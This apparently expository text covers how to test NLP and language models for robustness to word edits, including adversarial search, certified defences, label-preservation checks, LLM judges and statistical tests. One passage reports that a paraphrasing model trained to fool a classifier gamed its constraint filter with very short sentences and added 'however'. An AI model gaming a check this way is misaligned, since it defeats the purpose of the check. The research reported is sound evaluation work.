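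Four or even 64 copies are a negligible fraction of 10³¹ versions. The model can still learn general rules from them, such as that "film" and "movie" are interchangeable, but it sees almost none of the combinations in which many small effects add up. Augmentation should therefore work better on shorter text, and it did. In natural language inference, where the search could change only a short hypothesis, a simple model trained with augmentation kept 68.5% accuracy under the same kind of search, compared with 34.6% for the equivalent model on IMDB reviews.

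Training on failures that a search has already found doesn't solve the problem either. When Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 of them to the training data, the new model classified almost all of them correctly but was no harder to fool on new reviews. Jin and colleagues added the failures from the whole training set, which raised BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews only from 11.5% to 18.7%.

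*Adversarial training* runs a new search at every training step, because the most damaging edits change as the model changes. This makes training slow unless each search is quick, so HotFlip's gradients help. Ebrahimi and colleagues used adversarial training to reduce their search's success rate from 98% to 69%, whereas training on random character changes only reduced it to 96%. Adversarial training also slightly lowered the error on unedited news, from 8.3% to 7.7%. But to save time, they trained against a weaker search than the one they tested with, and the stronger search still caused errors on most texts.

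### Putting a box around the substitutes

Jia and colleagues took a different approach, called *interval bound propagation*, which covers all the versions at once. It works on the vectors that represent the words. Suppose that each vector has just two numbers, a and b, and that "superb" has two allowed substitutes:

| Word | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 3 | 2 |
| excellent | 2 | 1 |
| terrific | 2.5 | 0.5 |

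The smallest box that encloses all three words runs from 2 to 3 in a and from 0.5 to 2 in b. Now suppose that the model computes the score 2a − b − 1 and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. The lowest score in the box combines the smallest a with the largest b:

2 × 2 − 2 − 1 = 1.

This is above zero, so the answer is "positive" for every point in the box and therefore for all three words.

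The worst corner, with a = 2 and b = 2, does not correspond to any word. The lowest score of a real word is 2, for "excellent", so the bound is lower than it needs to be. If the model subtracted 2.5 instead of 1, all three words would still score above zero, but the worst corner would score −0.5, so the method could not certify the model. Failing to certify a model therefore does not show that any real edit makes it fail.

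In a full text, every word gets its own box. The layers of a neural network mostly compute weighted sums like the one above and then apply a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. For each sum, the method computes the lowest and highest possible values, and these form the box for the next layer. At the end, it checks whether the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for any other class. This takes little more computation than running the model normally, however many combinations of words the boxes contain.

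Because the boxes grow looser from layer to layer, the method certifies almost nothing for a normally trained network. Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep them tight. With L for the ordinary loss and U for the highest loss that the boxes allow, they minimised

(1 − κ) · L + κ · U,

where κ sets how much the worst case counts. They began with tiny boxes and enlarged them during training. They also let the network adjust the word vectors so that substitutes fitted into smaller boxes, without which no more than about 52% of reviews could be certified.

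Giving a word and all its substitutes the same vector would be a simpler way to make the model ignore substitutions, but it would also make some opposites indistinguishable. Substitutes have substitutes of their own, and these chains would leave 19,122 of 50,000 words with a single shared vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

The table shows the results for 1,000 IMDB reviews. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures in each row, because search can miss failures and boxes can fail to certify a robust model.

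| Training | Correct under evolutionary search | Certified correct for every substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified training | 75.0% | 74.2% |

After certified training, the two figures are almost the same. Computing the certificates for all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the evolutionary search took over three hours. However, accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 89% to 81%, and training took two to four times as long. The network also had trouble fitting its training data, classifying only 86% of it correctly.

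The certificate covers only substitutions from a fixed list, not inserted or deleted words, reordering or paraphrases. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to future work. The certificate also relies on every substitute on the list preserving the label. If one does not, such as "girl" for "kid", the certificate can guarantee a wrong answer, as happened with a certified digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues examined.

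### Combining search and boxes

Insertions and deletions are difficult to put in a box because they shift all the words that follow. During training, Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the most damaging deletions or duplications of words, then put boxes around the synonyms in the resulting texts. They use each method where it is more accurate, because search alone underestimates the worst loss and boxes alone can greatly overestimate it.

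They tested this on short film reviews, allowing up to two deleted function words, two duplicated words and two synonyms. These limits left few enough versions of each review to test them all.

| Training | Accuracy on originals | Correct on every version |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.4% | 42.4% |
| Random edits | 81.0% | 46.2% |
| Edits found by HotFlip | 81.2% | 51.0% |
| Search combined with boxes | 77.7% | 59.8% |

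Random edits helped least and the combined method helped most, again with some loss of ordinary accuracy. Larger sets of edits would produce too many versions to run, and the combined method would then provide no certificate, because its search doesn't cover all the deletions and duplications.

### Certificates by majority vote

Interval bounds require access to the model's weights. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids this with *randomised smoothing*, which needs only the model's outputs. The tester makes many random copies of a text by replacing words with synonyms, runs the model on each and takes the majority answer. Two texts that differ in a few synonyms have many possible copies in common, so their votes can't differ by much. If the majority is large enough, no allowed substitution can overturn it. This method produced the first practically useful certificates for BERT.

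The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a variant that hides words instead of replacing them. Each copy keeps s randomly chosen words out of n and hides the rest. If someone has changed d words, a copy that hides all of them is the same as it would have been for the original text. The remaining copies make up the share

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The edit can therefore change the vote for any answer by at most Δ. With two possible answers and a share p of the votes for the winner, the result is safe if p − Δ > 0.5.

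If a text has 20 words and each copy keeps five, one changed word gives Δ = 0.25, so the winning label needs more than 75% of the votes. Two changed words give Δ ≈ 0.45, so it needs about 95%. Three give Δ ≈ 0.60, so even a unanimous vote is not enough. Hiding more words would make it possible to certify more changes, but the model would then have to classify the text from two or three words.

These certificates apply to the majority vote, not to a single answer from the model. They also hold only with a stated confidence, often 95%, because the tester estimates p from a sample of copies.

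*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) extended the range of edits covered by deleting words at random from many copies of a text. An inserted word will be missing from many of the copies, so the method covers insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. It deletes a larger share of the words in long texts, which can spare more. Compared with earlier methods, this increased the average number of certified edits by more than 50%, while accuracy fell by no more than two points. The tests used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and 4,000 copies for each certificate.

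The more edits a method covers, the harder it is to be sure that they all preserve the label. Inserting a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a short review, though one word seldom decides whether a long email is spam. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning.

### How far certificates reach for large language models

Large language models are too big for most methods that follow bounds through a network, and companies often keep the weights private. Smoothing needs only the model's answers. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied it to GPT-3.5, an old model. They used 1,000 edited copies per input, so a set of 2,000 inputs would need two million. On average, they certified answers against 1.6 changed words for short film reviews, 3.5 for news items and 1.2 for school mathematics problems.

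Even these small numbers depend on strong assumptions. The method has a language model pick the most important words, and the certificate applies only to the shortened text. Changing a word in the full text could change which words the language model picks. The formula also multiplies Δ by a stability factor between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 increases the number of certified words. But that value would have to hold for every edit in the range, which a sample of copies of one text can't establish.

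The proof also assumes that two texts with the same kept words produce the same copy. This is true if a program fills the gaps using only the kept words. But Wang and colleagues fill them with synonyms of the hidden words, so changing a hidden word can change the copy. Their figures are therefore better treated as estimates than as guarantees.

A paraphrase usually changes far more than one or two words, and often their order, so these certificates don't cover it even if every assumption holds. Testers can measure how often a current language model fails on random rewordings and search for the worst one, but they can't yet prove that no rewording will change its answer.

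## Checking that the right answer survived the edit

A changed answer is a failure only if the edit preserved the label, and edits that didn't are far more common among reported failures than among all edits. Suppose a tester makes 10,000 edits, of which 97% preserve the label. A good model correctly changes its answer on 270 of the 300 bad edits and wrongly changes it on 2% of the 9,700 good ones, which is 194. The tester sees 464 reported failures, of which 270, or 58%, are false alarms. A better model would make fewer than 194 errors, so false alarms would make up an even larger share.

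A search makes this worse, because it keeps trying edits until the model's answer changes, and reversing the meaning is an easy way to change it. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had 43 crowd workers search by hand, replacing single words in film reviews and seeing a sentiment model's confidence after each change. The workers were told to preserve the meaning, but other readers found the original sentiment in only 58% of the edited reviews that fooled the model, compared with 90% of those that didn't. The workers fooled the model on 49% of reviews, so about 74% of all edited reviews kept their sentiment. A tester who measured that rate on a mixed sample and applied it to the reviews that fooled the model would have overestimated the number of real failures by more than a quarter.

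Programs preserved the sentiment of the same reviews more often than people did. The sentiment stayed the same in 93% of TextFooler's successful edits and in 82 to 86% of those from three other methods. The human editors needed far fewer queries, about 11 per successful edit.

### What readers see in edited reviews

The largest study of whether readers still see the original label is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023). They ran nine word-substitution methods against sentiment models on film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp. They then showed 378 people the edited texts that had fooled the models. In the main part of the survey, each person labelled five edited and five unedited texts in mixed order, without seeing the originals of the edited ones. No text was longer than 50 words.

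People gave the original label to 71.86% of the edited texts and 88.78% of the unedited ones. They judged 60.3% of the edited texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.4% of the unedited ones.

| Method | Readers gave original label | Shortfall against unedited text (points) | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 33.4 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 33.4 | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 25.3 | 68.5% |
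| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 17.7 | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 14.0 | 65.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 4.6 | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.9 | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.0 | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 1.3 | 59.1% |

Readers gave 28% of the edited texts a different label from the dataset's. They also disagreed with the dataset on 11% of unedited texts, because some reviews are ambiguous and some dataset labels are wrong. Editing therefore added about 17 points of disagreement. For IGA, the raw figure was 12.5%, but readers disagreed almost as often about unedited reviews, so editing accounts for little of it.

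The 17 points measure added disagreement, not the share of edits that did damage. If an edit cleanly reverses the sentiment, about 11% of readers will presumably still choose the old label, by the same kind of mistake. On that assumption, the share of reversed texts is

0.169 / (0.888 − 0.112) ≈ 0.22.

If some edits instead left readers guessing, the share of damaged texts would be even higher, because half the guesses would match the original label by chance. Readers were close to guessing on texts edited with BAE and CLARE.

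The three methods that take their substitutes from a masked language model (BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack) had three of the four largest shortfalls. TextFooler did much better here than in the word-by-word ratings by Hauser and colleagues, probably because a reader can often tell a review's sentiment from the words that the search didn't change.

Changing more words made texts look more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the original label. A limit on the number of changed words therefore does little to protect the label. The study covers only short English reviews, so the percentages may not hold for other tasks. Earlier checks were usually much smaller and had more favourable results. For *PromptRobust* (2023), five volunteers judged 100 edited prompts and found at least 85% acceptable for each type of edit.

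### Tightening the filter

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues tested how much of TextFooler's success depends on a loose filter. People rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that an edit preserved the meaning, and the researchers raised the similarity thresholds until the average rating was about 4 ("agree"). The final thresholds were a cosine similarity of 0.9 between each word and its replacement, and 0.98 between the original and edited sentences. The researchers also added a grammar checker.

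| Dataset | Success with the original filter | Success with the strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (inference) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (inference) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold mattered most. Removing it raised success again to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar checker added at most two points.

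Some of the lost successes may have been real model failures, because a sentence threshold of 0.98 also rejects many harmless edits, and the search can't use any edit that the filter rejects. The results show that TextFooler's original success rates depended heavily on edits that people would not accept, but they don't measure how often a model fails across all the edits people would accept.

### What each check misses

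Most automatic filters turn each text into a vector and compare the two. Changing a single word has little effect on this comparison. In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) give the example of adding "not" to "I do like the movie, though I did not watch it at cinema". A method that matches words between the texts can pair the new "not" with the old one and miss the reversal. Word vectors don't help much either. BERT's vectors for "accept" and "reject" have a similarity of 0.85, and those for "Tom" and "Jack" 0.98.

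Huang and colleagues ran 8,000 tests and recorded 3,262 failures. They had people check 500 of these and found that 44% were false alarms, slightly more than the 38% that Cho and colleagues found by hand. If 44% of all the failures were false alarms, about 1,830 were real, which lowers the failure rate from 41% to 23%. (The paper reports 1,435 real errors, but that is 44% of 3,262, so it is the number of false alarms.) Their own filter also compares the few words around each change, and selecting tests with it reduced the false alarms to 26%.

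*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) found that similarity scores also can't distinguish a faithful paraphrase from a text with a different quantifier, time range or degree of certainty, such as "most" for "all" or "will" for "may". A high average score is therefore weak evidence that the edits preserved the meaning. The reworded prompts in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had an average similarity of 0.93, well above the usual threshold of 0.80, but the researchers still asked people whether the prompts set the same task.

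An entailment check is better at detecting lost or added information. "Two patients died in March" entails "Two patients died", but not the other way round, so a filter that requires entailment in both directions should reject an edit that changes one into the other. It should also reject an edit that narrows a question from all patients to those over 60. A filter that looks only for contradictions would accept both edits. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, combined a contradiction check with a similarity threshold and trained a paraphrasing model to fool a classifier while passing both. The model got past the filter by writing very short sentences and by softening others with "however" at the beginning or end, so the researchers had to ban both. Even with these bans, one of the edits they listed as successful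 shortened "from EUR 59.9 million" to "from EUR 59".

Two-way entailment has the opposite weakness, because it can reject edits that preserve the label. For example, it rejects the added sentence "I saw it on a Tuesday" because the original text doesn't entail it, even though the sentiment is the same. The inference model used to check entailment can also be sensitive to wording. Faghih and colleagues combined two-way entailment with a language model as judge, and people agreed with the result on 92 to 98% of about 1,250 paraphrase pairs.

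### How far to trust a language model as judge

A language model can check whether the original and edited texts have the same right answer. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) tested two models on restaurant reviews that people had edited to change the opinion of only the food or only the service. In 92% of cases, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority of human labellers on whether an opinion had changed, about as often as a single labeller agreed with the others. Qwen3-32B agreed in only 77 to 84% of cases, mostly because it reported changes that people didn't see.

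Requiring both judges to approve an edit removed 84% of the faulty edits and raised the share of correct ones from 83% to 94%. But it also removed half of the good edits, partly because the judges objected to fluency and other changes that the human labels did not cover. A test built from the approved edits may leave out the kinds of wording that are hardest to verify.

Klein then planted errors in product reviews whose edits both judges had accepted. The table gives the share of faulty texts that passed. The ranges cover two sets of edits, one adding or removing negations and the other references to the writer.

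| Planted error | gpt-oss-120b alone | Both judges |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion reversed | 12–14% | 6–8% |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 58–68% | 16–18% |
| Minor fact changed | 88–90% | 70–88% |

The rule for accepting an edit allowed minor changes of meaning, which explains much of the last row. Such changes may be harmless in sentiment analysis, but in question answering a minor fact can be the answer. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, read a sample of the accepted edits and rated 12 to 22% of the negation edits as wrong, but they agreed with each other on only 73% of the whole sample, so their ratings don't settle the matter.

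Models are especially poor at detecting changes in how strong a claim is. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models grade whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of harmless edits but changed for only 31.9% of edits that most human annotators said made the claim go further. They changed for 45% of strengthened quantifiers, 30% of widened populations and 21% of deleted hedges. The models graded each claim separately, so a judge that sees both versions should do better.

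Judges can also be too strict. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna checked whether a negation applied to a whole question, and people agreed with it 84.6% of the time. Of the questions it rejected, 84% used "never", because it treated the word's reference to time as a change of meaning. Relying on this filter would have removed much of the "never" negation from the test.

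Human judgment is the usual standard, but annotators need clear instructions. Morris and colleagues recommend asking them whether the changes preserve the meaning, not how similar the two texts are. Even careful readers disagree about some edits. Chen and colleagues padded scientific claims with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something new. Most annotators judged that 67% of the first 46 padded or elaborated claims had changed direction. Rewriting the generator's instructions three times didn't solve this, but a program that searched for a fixed list of such phrases reduced the share to 11%. The annotators still disagreed about whether naming something more precisely changes a claim. If competent readers can't agree on the label, the tester should leave the item out or report it separately.

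### Correcting the failure rate

High agreement between a judge and people doesn't show that the judge can detect bad edits. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a judge found only five faults in 2,400 edits and agreed with human annotators 94% of the time. When nearly every edit is good, a judge that approves everything will also agree with people nearly always. The researchers therefore mixed some deliberately poor paraphrases into their human rating study. A tester can do the same:

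1. Collect a few hundred edits, including deliberately bad ones with a reversed negation, a changed number or a narrowed question. Have people label them, then run the filter. Report its *sensitivity*, the share of good edits it accepts, and its *specificity*, the share of bad edits it rejects.
2. Fix the thresholds and filter all the edits before running the model under test.
3. Draw one random sample from the reported failures and another from the passes. Have people label both, along with some unedited texts, without seeing the model's answers or the filter's verdicts. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which the researchers acknowledge pulls people towards it.
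4. Use the two samples to correct the failure rate.

Suppose 20,000 edits get through the filter and the model changes its answer on 3,000 of them, a raw failure rate of 15%. People read 200 of these failures and find that the label survived in 80, or 40%. They also read 200 passes and find that it survived in 196, or 98%. The estimated number of real failures is 0.40 × 3,000 = 1,200, and the number of good edits among the passes is 0.98 × 17,000 = 16,660. The corrected rate is

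1,200 / (1,200 + 16,660) ≈ 6.7%.

The 40% comes from a sample of failures and has a margin of about 7 points either way, so the true rate is probably between 5.6% and 7.8%. The other 2% of passes, about 340 edits, also matter because the model kept its answer when the right answer had changed.

Reading 200 failures for every model and every kind of edit soon becomes expensive. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to use a judge's verdicts instead. Let θ be the share of reported failures in which the label really survived, p the share the judge accepts, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge accepts good edits at rate q₁ and bad ones at rate 1 − q₀, so p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀), which gives

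θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this correction to a judge that decided whether two comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On a hand-labelled sample, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (q₁ = 0.871) and 91 of 94 different ones (q₀ = 0.968). If a judge with those rates accepted 36.8% of the 3,000 failures, the corrected share would be

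(0.368 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) ≈ 0.40.

The margin would be about 5 points, slightly smaller than the margin from reading 200 failures directly. With a weaker judge, reading failures directly would be more precise for the same number of hand labels.

The denominator, Youden's J, determines how much the formula magnifies errors. The pair of judges that Klein tested had a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.84, so J was 0.34 and any error in p would roughly triple. Such a strict filter is useful for building a clean test but poor for estimating a rate. The formula also needs enough hand labels of both kinds. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity estimate was based on only three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative.

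A judge's error rates may vary from model to model, so calibrating it once and reusing the result for every model can mislead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, where one judge's J was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. Using a shared calibration produced a confident estimate that ranked the two models' accuracy in the wrong order. The judges in that paper graded answers rather than edits, but the same error can happen here because different models fail on different edits. At a minimum, the tester should label some failures from each model and check that the judge's error rates are similar.

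### Systems under attack

Researchers who study attacks may reply that a spammer doesn't care whether a message reads naturally. This is a good reason to drop or loosen the naturalness requirement, but the label must still survive the edit. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who distributes an illegal PDF, whose readers know the text has been altered and don't mind as long as they can understand it. But if an edit turns hate speech into something no reader finds hateful, the attack has failed, and a filter is right to let the text through.

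How natural a text must look depends on who will read it. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news and phishing have to convince a person after they get past the software, and ask researchers to specify the system and attacker they have in mind. An attacker needs only one edit that works, so the rate of false alarms matters less than whether any of the failures checked is real. Even with the strict filter, TextFooler fooled the model on 5 to 15% of texts, which is a serious weakness in a spam filter if the sender can try another message.

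## Scoring the test and ruling out chance

Once the bad edits are gone, the tester has a long list of right and wrong answers and has to reduce it to a few scores. The choice of score matters, because the same answers can make a model look perfectly stable or quite unreliable. Suppose a model answers ten questions in five wordings each, the original and four paraphrases:

| Number of questions | Original | Paraphrases |
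|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | four right |
| 3 | right | three right, one wrong |
| 1 | wrong | three right, one wrong |
| 1 | wrong | four wrong |

The model gets 80% of the original questions right. Across all wordings, including the originals, it gets 40 of 50 answers right, also 80%, so rewording did not lower its average accuracy. But it gets every wording right for only half of the questions.

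Let n be the number of questions, k the number of wordings of each (the original included) and sᵢ the number of wordings in which the model answers question i correctly. The usual measures are:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | share of originals answered correctly | 80% |
| Mean accuracy | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / (n · k) | 80% |
| Strict accuracy | share of questions with sᵢ = k | 50% |
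| At-least-once accuracy | share of questions with sᵢ ≥ 1 | 90% |
| Disagreement | share of questions with 0 < sᵢ < k | 40% |

The change in mean accuracy is the accuracy on the paraphrases minus the accuracy on the originals, here 32/40 − 8/10 = 0. Counting the flips in each direction explains the zero. There are 40 comparisons between an original and a paraphrase. In three of them the edit broke a right answer, and in three it repaired a wrong one. Both rates are 3/40, or 7.5%, and they cancel, because

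change in mean accuracy = repair rate − breakage rate.

Studies of attacks usually divide the broken answers by the number that were right to begin with, which here gives 3/32, or 9.4%.

The disagreement rate depends on whether the tester compares grades or answers. The table is based on grades, so the question that the model always got wrong counts as agreement. If the model gave different wrong answers to that question, comparing answers would raise the rate to 50%.

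The *worst-of-k* score is the average of each question's lowest score across its k wordings. With right-or-wrong grades it equals strict accuracy, but it also allows partial credit, so a question that scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 counts as 0.4. It is easy to confuse with the accuracy of the worst single wording, which a tester can compute when every question uses the same k prompt templates. In the example, the four questions with mixed results could be answered wrongly under different templates. Every template would then score exactly 80%, although the worst-of-five score is 50%.

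### Fixing the number of wordings

Each added wording is another chance to fail, so strict accuracy can only fall or stay level as k grows, while at-least-once accuracy can only rise or stay level. If the tester had used a random selection of the five wordings, the expected scores would have been:

| Wordings used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 80% | 71% | 63% | 56% | 50% |
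| At-least-once accuracy | 80% | 89% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A strict accuracy of 63% in one study and 50% in another may therefore come from the same model. The tester should fix k before the test and report it. A tester who used K wordings can still compare results with a study that used a smaller number, k. If the model got a question right in s of the K wordings, the chance that it got all of k randomly chosen wordings right is C(s, k) / C(K, k). The average of this chance over the questions is the expected strict accuracy for k.

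Chance alone also lowers strict accuracy. A model that gets each answer right with probability 0.98, whatever the wording, has a strict accuracy of 90% over five wordings and 67% over twenty. At-least-once accuracy instead rewards guessing, since a model that guesses at random among four options gets at least one of five wordings right 76% of the time.

### Testing whether a drop is real

Now take 1,000 questions with one edited version each, and suppose that accuracy falls from 60% to 57%. Whether this could be chance depends on how many answers changed. Let a be the number of questions that the edit broke and b the number that it repaired. If the edit makes no difference on average, each changed grade is like a coin toss, as likely to be a loss as a gain, and a − b will typically be about as large as √(a + b). McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, compares the two:

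(a − b)² / (a + b).

With 60 broken and 30 repaired predictions, McNemar's statistic is 30²/90 = 10. With 300 broken and 270 repaired, it is 30²/570 ≈ 1.6. Both drops are three points, but chance produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the first drop is probably real and the second could easily be luck.

The second model is still more worrying, because its grade changed on 57% of the questions, more often than if it had tossed a coin for every answer. McNemar's test checks only whether losses outnumber gains, so a tester should report the two flip rates alongside the test result.

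The formula leaves out questions whose grade stayed the same because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) notes, they carry no information about a difference. That paper also subtracts 1 from the difference between the two counts before squaring, a common correction that lowers the 10 above to 9.3. When there are few flips, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. For 8 broken and 2 repaired, the plain formula puts the chance of a split at least this uneven at 6%, but the exact figure is 11%.

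Ignoring the pairing wastes information. Treating 60% and 57% as scores on two unrelated sets of questions gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference, which is too large for either drop to be significant. In the first case, the paired standard error is only 0.9 points.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied the test to 25,282 questions. The calculation is the same, although they changed the model instead of the questions, running Llama 3.1 8B with less precise arithmetic. Flip rates alone would not have distinguished two of the versions. In one, 8.7% of the grades changed and accuracy stayed level. In the other, 9.0% changed and accuracy fell by 0.8 points, a drop that chance would produce about twice in 100,000 tries.

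### Models that vary on identical input

Kübler and colleagues also reran the unmodified model with the same command and random sampling switched off, and 1.3% of the grades changed. Different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. Rounding causes these changes, because a computer can get slightly different sums when it adds the same numbers in a different order.

Some current models vary far more than this. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second. Seven of the 18 verdicts changed, but the totals were close because the changes nearly cancelled out.

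Some answers change even when a model is rerun on the same input, so Weng and colleagues subtracted a rerun baseline from their flip rates. If 12% of answers change after rewording and 7% change on a plain rerun, rewording accounts for roughly 5 percentage points.

Rerunning both the original and the edited inputs is safer than rerunning only the originals. If a model answers "yes" with probability p to the original wording and q to the edited one, and otherwise "no", the two wordings get different answers with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the original differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the edit with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two rerun rates leaves (p − q)², which is zero only if the edit has no effect. Subtracting only the original's rerun rate can mislead. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, the two wordings get different answers 42% of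 the time and two runs of the original differ 48% of the time, so the edit would seem to change answers less often than repetition does.

Repeated runs also make small drops easier to detect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from a model's varying answers from the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired test. A paired test lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang compared models, but the same reasoning applies to one model on two wordings. Extra runs don't reduce the noise from the choice of questions, however. For tests with fewer than a few hundred items, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the standard formulas usually make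 error bars much too narrow.

### Many variants of one question

A tester who writes 50 variants of each of 100 questions gets 5,000 results, but they are worth far fewer than 5,000 independent ones. A model that finds one variant easy will probably find the others easy too. If ρ is the correlation between results on two variants of the same question, N results in groups of m are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

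independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 5,000 results are worth 196. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, standard errors that allow for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times the usual ones. McNemar's test has the same limitation, so a tester can't enter four paraphrases of a question as four separate pairs.

One remedy is to resample whole questions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for paraphrases. For a test with 100 questions, a program draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the variants of each. It recalculates the score, repeats the draw and calculation a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that account for both pairing and grouping at once.

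The alternative is a *mixed-effects model*, which estimates the effect of the edit while allowing each question its own difficulty. If P is the probability of a right answer,

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β · V + uᵢ,

where V is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The term uᵢ is how much easier or harder question i is than average, and the model assumes that these values follow a bell curve. The number of interest is e^β, the *odds ratio*. If it is 0.5, the edit halves the odds of a right answer, so a question with odds of 3 to 1 (75%) drops to 1.5 to 1 (60%).

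### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

The best-known argument about these issues concerns school mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the names and numbers in 100 word problems from GSM8K, a widely used test, with variables. They generated 50 variants of each problem and tested 25 models, all now old. Most did worse on the variants. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 53% to 41%, though GPT-4o stayed at 95%. The researchers suspected that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that the models could not reason logically and were imitating solutions from their training data.

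Changing a number in a problem changes the right answer, so it is not a label-preserving edit. A tester can still grade the result, because the template calculates the new answer. But the new number can also change how hard the problem is. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, of which 31 are blocks, 8 are stuffed animals, 9 are rings and the rest are bouncy balls. The answer is 14 bouncy balls. One variant has 238 toys, with 71, 47 and 30 of the first three kinds, so the answer is 90. The steps are the same, but the arithmetic is harder. Mistral 7B Instruct added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148, subtracted 238 from that, and concluded that the problem contained an error.

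Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, pointed out that this template could never have produced the original, because it draws the total from 100 to 500. They estimated that the larger numbers would lower the share of variants with all three sums right from 87% to 82% for Phi-3.5-mini, and by less than one point for Llama 3 8B Instruct. This estimate covers only one template, and results from Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that arithmetic errors explain only part of the drop in accuracy. When they checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's solutions, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. Over four steps, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, but the model's accuracy fell by 8.

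The other disagreement was over whether chance could explain the variation in scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasized the variation between their 50 sets of 100 variants, on which Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points. But if a model has a 79% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.79 × 0.21) ≈ 4.1 points, and its best and worst scores across 50 sets will usually be about 18 points apart. The observed standard deviation was 3.0 points. Ivanova and colleagues concluded that the variation was unsurprising.

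Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the drop by comparing the 50 variant scores with the original score, and found it significant for most models. Their test treats the original score as exact, although it comes from only 100 answers and has a standard error of about 4 points when accuracy is near 80%. Ivanova and colleagues allowed for this error and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, while one did significantly better. They may have missed some real drops because they had no results for individual questions and so couldn't pair each question's original and variant results.

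Two of those four results also look like errors in the published scores. In the original table, five base models have the same variant scores as their instruction-tuned versions, presumably because someone copied a number. According to these scores, Gemma 7B fell from 50% to 26% and Llama 3 8B rose from 61% to 75%. In a later re-test, Gemma 7B stayed at 48% and Llama 3 8B fell from 55% to 47%.

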